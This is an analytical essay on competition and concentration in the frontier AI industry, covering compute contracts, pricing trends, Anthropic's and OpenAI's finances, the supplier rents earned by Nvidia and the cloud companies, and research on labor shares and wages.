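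The worry about exclusive contracts has eased since 2024, when Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI now also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave. The partnerships with cloud companies may even have added competitors. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to afford the compute to challenge Google, which had invented the design behind modern language models and had far more money. The contracts also gave cloud companies access to their partners' models and methods, and one cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive.

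Vertical integration has similarly mixed effects. A developer that buys Nvidia's chips pays Nvidia's markup, and one that rents them from a cloud company pays that company's markup too. Google has its own chips and cloud, so it avoids much of this expense. Korinek and Vipra note that removing these extra markups can lower the price buyers pay. But an integrated firm can refuse to supply its rivals or charge them more, and even if it treats them fairly, they have to match its prices despite their higher costs.

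### Has research become the main barrier?

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and predicted costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's figures now suggest that many frontier models cost far less. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations of training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

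An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Many companies could afford this, yet very few have a frontier model.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that training costs keep falling. But finding those algorithms takes researchers and many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, the fixed cost that keeps firms out is increasingly the cost of the research program behind the model, and a company that could fund only one training run would be unlikely to reach the frontier.

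A good algorithm costs almost nothing to copy once it is public, so the advantage it gives depends on secrecy. Korinek and Vipra observe that most laboratories shared their methods quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that competition has since ended this. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

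Some discoveries also help large developers more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example about "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run with 100,000 times the compute 4 times as efficient. If many innovations work like this, the leading developers benefit most even from published methods.

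### Can rivals hire the know-how?

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, so hiring is one way around secrecy. Korinek and Vipra explain that a newcomer has to pay extra to attract researchers, because they want to work where there is plenty of compute and where they can learn from other good researchers. Large companies have sometimes hired most of a startup's team at once. In 2024, for example, Microsoft took on Inflection's founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

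Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to count AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs from keywords in titles and descriptions. Among firms that hired any AI workers from other firms, the top tenth received 73.0% of the moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth received about 83%.

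Past hiring also helped firms hire more. In the United States, a firm with twice as many accumulated AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure was about 1.95, a small difference that can build up over time.

However, the leading group changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how central they were to the network of job moves and defined the top tenth as the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core firms in the AI network were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. Each year, 3.6% of firms outside the AI core entered it, compared with 1.1% in the other network.

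This fits Korinek and Vipra's account of cumulative advantage, but it also supports Goldstein and Salib's belief that outsiders can break in. It is only indirect evidence about frontier developers, because the American network had 2,255 firms in 2022 and its core contained more than 200 of them, including JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Some of the turnover may also be noise, because rankings based on fewer moves change more easily. The data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, before the most intense competition for researchers began.

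### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe one way a small lead could become a monopoly. The laboratory with the best model can do research faster, which helps it build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up its research again. They add that this would not happen if further progress became difficult so quickly that the leader slowed down and the others caught up.

This mechanism already appears to be operating. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when AI makes capabilities advance at least twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, and concluded after reading it that Anthropic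 had probably crossed the threshold already. METR itself stressed that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Faster research can widen the capability gap between two laboratories even if the time gap stays the same. Suppose one laboratory follows the same path as another, three months behind. If capabilities double every six months, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI shortens the doubling time to three months for both and the lag doesn't change, the leader's model is twice as capable. Customers who need the best model would have more reason to pay for it, so the leader's rents could rise without any firm leaving the market.

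The lead, measured in months, grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If a leader three months ahead doubled its pace while its rivals kept theirs, then after a year it would be ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace. METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't show whether other developers have sped up as much. A leader that used its best model internally and sold a weaker one would be more likely to pull away, because rivals could not buy the same help with their research. Employees who moved to rivals would also take less know-how with them if AI systems did more of the work, because those systems would stay with the company.

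## When developers compete, who keeps the money?

Customers have gained a lot from competition among frontier developers, because the price of a given level of capability falls several-fold each year. Most of what customers pay goes to the companies that supply computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and kept about 15 cents as adjusted profit, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. Nvidia and the cloud companies earned high margins over the same period.

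### Prices at a fixed capability and at the frontier

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on whether one compares the price per token or the cost of a whole test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of completing standard tests by multiplying each model's price per token, taken from old price lists, by the number of tokens it used. This cost is more informative than the price per token because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer.

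Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on graduate-level science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and about 12 a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). These figures cover only models that were good value when they were released. Across all models, the factors were about 4 and 7. There were too few data on software engineering to rule out a price rise. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but its estimates did not account for the increase in the number of tokens used.

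The cost of running the best model of the day, however, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the same tests. If the price per token halves but the new leader uses ten times as many tokens, a task costs five times as much. Buyers who always want the best model therefore pay more each year, even though the price of last year's quality falls sharply.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in the price per token. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.6 years for mid-priced models, but flagship prices had no clear trend. The fits are weak. Du also defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model that sold for $4 would count as mid-priced. This definition could easily hide a fall in flagship prices.

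In late 2026, even flagship models became cheaper per token. In September, OpenAI released its two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic released cheaper models within hours (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). On November 9, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Eight days later, OpenAI replaced Astra with a cheaper version (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*). The new Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), which is still 80 times the price of Luna.

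### Lower costs or lower markups?

A price can fall because the product costs less to supply or because the seller accepts a smaller markup. Only a smaller markup takes income away from developers. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two using open-weight models. Competition between cloud companies should keep the price of such a model close to cost, so its price trend should measure the fall in cost. If prices across the market fall faster than that, the difference may come from shrinking markups.

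The table applies this reasoning to their estimates for good-value models. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

| Source of the annual price fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, perhaps lower markups | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the remainder explains about 9% of the fall for science and 37% for mathematics, and lower costs explain the rest. The hardware figure looks sound, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The remainder is much less certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for the whole market overlap widely, and closed developers may have cut their costs faster than open ones did.

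In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, for $0.55 per million input tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 for its comparable model, o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's premium reflected market power and not cost. That goes a little too far, because R1 may have been cheaper to run, but the price gap does show that a rival could supply similar reasoning for far less. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an open-weight model can hold prices down just by giving customers the option to switch, even if few do.

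Anthropic's accounts suggest that its markup is rising. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times that cost. A year earlier, revenue was about 1.1 times the cost, which is consistent with the near-cost pricing of late 2024 that INET's *Neural Network Effects* also described.

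This is an average for one company whose mix of products changed a lot, and accountants' "cost of revenue" only approximates the cost of one more unit. Still, it suggests that a developer can cut its prices and widen its markup at the same time if its costs fall faster. Buyers seem willing to accept the wider markup. *State of AI* (2026) studies usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. It describes overall demand as insensitive to price and finds that many users pay extra for quality or reliability, though hobbyists move quickly to cheaper models.

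### What the developers earn

A markup of seven would make most companies extremely profitable, but a frontier developer has to pay for research out of it. Anthropic first published detailed accounts on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Tully (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. First-half revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion, a 10% margin. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

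An amendment of November 2 added figures for the third quarter, when the margin shrank. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
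| Compute per dollar of revenue | 70 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out employees' stock pay and, in the third quarter, $2.0 billion for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Stock pay is still a cost to the owners because it gives employees part of the company. The prospectus also shows a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value along with Anthropic. That increase added to the reported loss without a comparable amount of cash leaving the company.

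Competition reduced Anthropic's revenue slightly. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Higher computing costs hurt Anthropic far more. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on the donation program and on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

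OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI's investors are in effect paying for part of what its users and suppliers receive.

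Outsiders can't tell whether Google's Gemini models make or lose money, because the company doesn't publish a profit figure for them. Google earns money from the models through search, advertising, subscriptions and its cloud business, and its parent company, Alphabet, records much of their development cost centrally.

On these figures, frontier developers earn little or no rent so far. Even Anthropic's 15% comes before any return to investors, who had put in $141 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors expect this to change. Before the share sale, Tully reported an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, nearly 200 times Anthropic's adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Expected profits have therefore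 already made existing shareholders wealthier, though competition from rivals might keep those profits from being earned.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than it has ever earned. Published totals differ because they count different contracts. The broadest, $900.9 billion, comes from an amendment of November 10 and covers purchases and leases of all kinds through 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the smallest total, $276 billion, which includes only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

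| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main partners; up to $750 billion with chip leases | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, 70% of them non-cancellable by value | Tully |
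| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in force on September 30 or signed since | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on November 10 | EconoTimes |

These totals are spread over several years. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. The commitments may also understate what Anthropic will spend. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that they leave out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031.

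These contracts affect who gains from a price war. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many of them can leave with little or no notice. But the cloud companies get their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, provided they deliver it. If rivals forced Anthropic to cut its prices by a fifth and demand didn't grow, Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss, not its suppliers.

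Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing quickly. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due for compute. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need to take in about $122 billion. It does have large reserves, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans for a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

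### Why rents can move up the supply chain

Wolfers warned that Nvidia could take the gain from competing developers. Suppose, for example, that a business would pay up to $10 for a task. The computing costs $1 to supply and the developer's other costs are $2, which leaves $7 to divide.

| Developers | Chip suppliers | Price of the task | Customer gains | Developers gain | Chip suppliers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
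| One | Many | $10 | $0 | $7 | $0 |
| Many | One | $10 | $0 | $0 | $7 |
| Many | Many | $3 | $7 | $0 | $0 |

When many developers need chips from one supplier, they bid against each other until the computing costs them $8. Each then charges $10 and makes no profit. Adding more developers would not lower the price for the customer. The example is exaggerated, because real customers differ in what they will pay. A supplier that charged $8 would lose every task worth less than $10, so it would usually charge less and leave some customers with a gain.

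Suppliers can also earn rent without a monopoly if capacity is short. Anthropic, for example, gets compute from several competing companies and runs its models on four families of chips, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, yet it still paid a premium for short-term capacity it needed immediately. These rents attract investment and should shrink once new capacity arrives, but Epoch AI estimates that a data center using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

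Rents can also move toward the customer's end of the chain. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that as token prices fall toward commodity levels, profits shift to whatever makes switching difficult, such as an assistant's memory of its user or the software connecting it to a company's systems. A business might pay almost nothing extra per token and still be reluctant to leave an assistant that had learned its procedures over two years. Developers may own these products themselves, so they could recover some of the profit they lose on tokens.

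### Have rivals' chips reduced Nvidia's margin?

If rents are moving to suppliers, the suppliers' margins should stay high while developers compete on price. The suppliers' reported results for the third quarters of 2023 and 2025 (for Nvidia, the quarters ending in October) mostly fit this.

| Supplier | Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Gross margin | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| TSMC | Gross margin | 54.3% | 59.5% |
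| Amazon's cloud | Operating margin | 30% | 35% |
| Google's cloud | Operating margin | 3% | 24% |

Operating margins also deduct research, sales and administration, so the rows are not directly comparable. The evidence for the cloud companies is weaker because they sell a lot of ordinary computing, and Google's cloud was still recovering from years of losses. Only the part of their operating margin above a normal return on very expensive data centers counts as rent.

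Nvidia's case is stronger. Its gross margin was back near 75% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, by which time Google and Amazon had both deployed their own chips on a large scale. That implies a gross profit of about $80 billion on its data-center sales that quarter, compared with Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in its third quarter. But Nvidia's margin was already 74% in 2023, when OpenAI had a large lead and developers competed much less, so competition between developers can't be the main reason for it. Nvidia now sells more chips at that margin than it did then.

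Tracing one dollar paid to Anthropic shows the rough proportions. Anthropic spends 58 cents on compute. If a cloud company supplied all of it at Amazon's operating margin, it would keep 20 cents and spend 38. Suppose that 30 of those 38 cents pay for the data center. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost, which would be 24 of those 30 cents. If all of that went to Nvidia, its gross profit would be about 18 cents. The two suppliers would then keep 38 cents between them, compared with 15 for Anthropic. The figure for Nvidia is too high, since much of Anthropic's computing runs on Google's and Amazon's chips, but in those cases the cloud company keeps the chip designer's profit too.

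Rivals' chips have so far taken some of Nvidia's potential sales without visibly reducing its margin. This is to be expected during a shortage, when every supplier can sell all it makes without undercutting Nvidia. The effect of competition on Nvidia's margin will be clearer once capacity catches up with demand. Even now, having an alternative helps large buyers negotiate, and Nvidia might have charged more if they had none. But if Anthropic buys Google's chips at a price just below Nvidia's, most of the rent goes to Alphabet's shareholders instead of Nvidia's.

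### What buyers keep

Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology. He modeled innovation as a fall in production costs that firms pass on to buyers partly at first and more fully later. He then used data on productivity and profits in American business, rather than a tally of inventors' earnings, to estimate how much firms could have kept.

A simple formula shows how the 7% that he thought innovators captured at first turns into roughly 2%. If an innovation produces the same benefit every year and people discount future benefits at a rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total value is

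*share = a × r / (r + d)*

where *a* is the share kept at the start and *d* is the rate at which the extra profit shrinks. With *a* = 7%, *d* = 20% and a discount rate of 9%, the share is 2.2%. The innovator's profit fades within a few years, while the public's benefit continues indefinitely.

The share could be lower or higher for AI. If competitors matched each new model so quickly that extra profits shrank by 70% a year, the share would fall to 0.8%. If a leader started with 30% and lost only 5% of its extra profit a year, because it kept its methods secret and used its best models to speed up its own research, the share would be 19%. Today's rapid price cuts look more like the first case. The large markup on Anthropic's tokens is a reason for caution, although most of it currently pays for research.

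Nordhaus's figure also doesn't show how much the whole AI supply chain will keep. He measured profits from innovation, but the owner of a power plant or a half-empty data center can profit from a shortage without inventing anything. Even a small percentage could be a large sum. If AI eventually produced $10 trillion in benefits a year, 2.2% would be $220 billion, probably shared among few owners.

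The best-known estimate of what consumers gain from generative AI comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. In online experiments, they asked American adults whether they would give up generative AI for a month for various sums, and the average user wanted $98. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year. The main developers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, they would have kept only about 7% of the two amounts combined.

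People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $97 billion may be too high. It also measures the value of having AI at all, not of having several developers. A user who wants $98 to go without any chatbot might want only $5 to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Competition protects the difference for the user, because a monopolist could try to charge most of the $98, while a developer with close rivals can charge only for what makes its own product better.

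Much of the direct gain goes to businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. If AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, law firms that compete for clients will have to lower their fees. A firm with little competition can keep its fees the same, and its partners will take the saving as profit. How widely the benefits of cheap AI spread therefore depends partly on competition in the industries that use it.

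## What has concentration done to incomes so far?

Between 1982 and 2012, labor's share of income fell most in the American industries where sales became most concentrated. This happened mainly because business moved to highly productive firms with low labor shares, a shift that tougher competition can cause. AI's effects on jobs, pay and output still look small, and researchers have trouble separating them from the effects of interest rates and the pandemic. None of the main studies isolates the effect of having more or fewer AI suppliers.

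### Superstar firms and the labor share

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses payroll and sales figures that the US Economic Census collects every five years. The data cover 676 industries in six sectors that make up about 80% of American employment and output. The paper measures concentration mainly by the share of an industry's sales that went to its four or twenty largest firms.

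In manufacturing, when the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 10 percentage points over five years, the labor share typically fell by about 1.5 points. The relationship was negative in all six sectors and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. It generally persisted when Autor and colleagues controlled for the number of firms, which suggests that how unevenly firms divide the market matters more than how many there are. If so, five equal-sized AI developers could affect incomes differently from one giant and four small rivals.

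They then asked whether typical firms had cut labor's share or whether business had moved to firms where it was already low. In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added (roughly sales minus the cost of materials) fell by 16.1 percentage points. The average surviving firm's labor share fell by only 2.9 points. Business moving between surviving firms accounted for 13.2 points, and the effects of firms closing and opening canceled out. When pay includes benefits such as health insurance, almost the whole fall came from business moving between firms.

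This split depends partly on the method, which gives every firm equal weight when averaging changes within firms. When large firms get more weight, declining labor shares inside the largest ones account for more of the fall. The overall fall was much clearer in manufacturing than elsewhere. Payroll as a share of sales hardly changed in wholesale trade and services, and it rose in finance.

### How competition can raise concentration

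The explanation that Autor and colleagues propose starts from a simple formula for a firm's labor share:

*labor share = α / markup*

Here α is the percentage by which a firm's output rises when it uses 1% more labor. For a given α, a firm with a higher markup pays a smaller share of its income to workers. The most productive firms have low costs, so they can undercut their rivals and still charge a high markup.

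Suppose buyers find it easier to compare prices. Every firm has to accept a smaller markup, which raises its own labor share. But buyers also move to the most productive firm, where the labor share is low. In this invented industry, α is 0.8 and the leading firm's share of value added rises from 30% to 70%.

| | Leading firm | Other firms | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup before | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
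| Markup after | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Labor share before | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| Labor share after | 53% | 67% | 57% |

The industry's average markup has risen and its labor share has fallen, even though every firm now has a lower markup and a higher labor share. A regulator who looked only at these industry figures might conclude that competition had weakened.

The result could also go the other way in the model, depending on how far ahead the best firms are. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, a common assumption in economics, the two effects cancel exactly. If the best firms are further ahead than a Pareto distribution implies, tougher competition lowers the labor share.

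Weaker antitrust enforcement could also have raised concentration. Autor and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause, because productivity and patents grew faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated, and similar trends appeared in Europe despite tougher enforcement. They don't rule it out for particular industries, such as health care. They also found that concentration rose more, and labor shares fell more, in industries where new patents had begun to attract citations more slowly. Know-how may have been spreading more slowly from leading firms to others in those industries, as may be happening in AI now that frontier developers publish less of their research.

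Something similar could happen as companies adopt AI. If a business stops paying a consulting firm, which spends most of its revenue on salaries, and pays Anthropic instead, 58 cents of each dollar goes to compute. The labor share could then fall even if developers compete fiercely and earn no rent.

### Have markups really risen?

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the average American firm's markup, the percentage by which its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup didn't change. The average rose because the highest markups grew and because sales moved to firms that already had high markups, which fits the superstar account.

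Companies don't publish the cost of one more unit, so economists infer the markup from spending on inputs that a firm can adjust quickly, such as labor and materials:

*markup = α × sales / spending on those inputs*

In this version, α measures how output responds to those inputs. If α is 0.85 and a firm spends 70 cents of each dollar of sales on them, its markup is 1.21. If spending falls to 53 cents, the markup appears to rise to 1.60. But if new technology has also reduced α to 0.64, the markup is still 1.21. The result therefore depends heavily on α, which economists also have to estimate. An employer that can hold down wages would also spend less on labor, which could be mistaken for the power to charge customers more.

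The choice of firms also affects the results. Equitable Growth's *Markups, macroeconomics, and the changing U.S. economy* points out that the data include only publicly traded companies. In a comment with the same title as the original paper, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) report that the result depends on undisclosed restrictions that drop 27% of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rise less until late in the period, and finance and insurance firms account for almost all of the increase. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, still concludes that markups have risen since 1980, in the United States and worldwide.

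Critics also question the evidence on concentration. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, summarizes a critique by the economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, who note that studies of narrower markets, made up of products that customers treat as substitutes, find lower or falling concentration. ITIF adds that concentration tends to look much lower once imports are counted. This is a fair objection to treating census industries as markets, but a weaker one to the findings on labor. When Autor and colleagues allowed for imports, the relationship between concentration and the labor share in manufacturing barely weakened.

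Their own markup estimates use census data on manufacturers, so the dispute over listed companies doesn't affect them directly. By one method, the average markup in manufacturing rose from about 1.2 to 1.8, while the median stayed flat or, in some versions, fell. The evidence that leading manufacturers pulled away from the rest is therefore stronger than the evidence that market power rose across the whole economy.

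Even if markups have really risen, customers aren't necessarily worse off. As Conlon, Miller and colleagues explain in *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?*, the percentage change in a price is roughly the percentage change in the markup plus the percentage change in the cost of one more unit. If the markup rose from 1.21 to 1.61, prices would rise by a third with costs unchanged, but a 25% fall in costs would cancel out the increase. Anthropic's customers seem to be in a similar position, since its prices have fallen while its markup has grown.

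### Pay gaps between firms

Concentration could also affect inequality among workers if successful firms pay more. In *Firming Up Inequality*, Song, Price and colleagues (2019) studied what American workers earned and which firms employed them from 1978 to 2013. They attributed two-thirds of the rise in earnings inequality to growing differences in average pay between firms, and one-third to growing pay differences within firms.

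Most of the growing gap between firms came from changes in who worked where. Highly paid workers increasingly joined high-paying firms and worked alongside each other. A firm that employs only engineers and contracts out its cleaning has a higher average wage than one that employs both engineers and cleaners, even if the pay for each job is the same in both cases.

Still, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, concludes in *The Company You Keep* that a worker's employer matters far more than their industry. A frontier developer that pays very high salaries to a few thousand people adds to the pay gap between firms. A second developer that bids for the same researchers could widen that gap further, even while it reduces the first one's profits.

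### Does AI favor large firms?

Early evidence suggested that AI investment increased concentration. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured firms' investment in AI from their employees' résumés. Firms that invested more in the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly through new products. This growth was concentrated among larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. The results held when the researchers used differences in firms' access to AI graduates from nearby or connected universities to separate the effect of AI from other causes of growth.

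That study covered companies that hired specialists to build their own systems, which large firms could afford more easily. Li and colleagues found a related advantage in records of job moves that end in 2022. When a firm became one standard deviation more central to the network of AI workers' moves, its enterprise value (the value of its shares and debt, minus cash) was about 2.3% higher the next year. They compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for the size of its AI workforce. But AI workers may be drawn to firms whose prospects are improving for other reasons.

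Since ChatGPT's release, small companies have been able to rent a model without hiring anyone to build it. Cai and colleagues (2025) compared business registrations before and after the release and found more new firms started by first-time founders and by people with few resources. The new firms also had smaller founding teams and fewer shareholders. This summary of the study comes from *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favors light regulation. The review infers that AI strengthens competition among the businesses that use it, even if few companies supply the models.

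The number of new firms is only part of what matters for incomes, because many close or stay tiny. Superstar firms can also take a growing share of sales even as the number of companies rises. Adoption is uneven too. In an OECD survey cited in the same review, about 31% of small and medium-sized businesses in seven countries used generative AI by 2024, and 83% of those users reported no change in staff numbers. The evidence so far suggests AI makes it easier to start a business, but it is too early to tell whether small firms will gain market share.

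### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarize in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

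RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with 33.4 million on the trend line, a gap of 4.5%. The gap would disappear if the trend had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason. The decline also began only a month after the release of GPT-4, which is very early for AI to have changed how companies hire. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

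A narrower finding in the same report is clearer evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. However, some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

Studies that compare workers with different exposure to AI can rule out more of these alternatives. The International Center for Law & Economics summarizes several such studies. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell about 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while employment of senior workers held steady. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers about ChatGPT use to government records in 11 exposed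 occupations. They found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

Findings on wages conflict. Hartley and colleagues (2026) found small positive effects in the United States, according to the same review. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, compared with other occupations. They found a larger fall, 10.7%, for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and no significant effect on top earners or on employment.

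Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. If so, cheap AI is already moving income from workers to owners outside the AI industry. But their comparison of occupations doesn't show what happened to employers' profits, and other changes since 2023 could have affected low-paid occupations differently. They also measure AI use only from conversations with Claude, which may miss use in jobs where people prefer other models.

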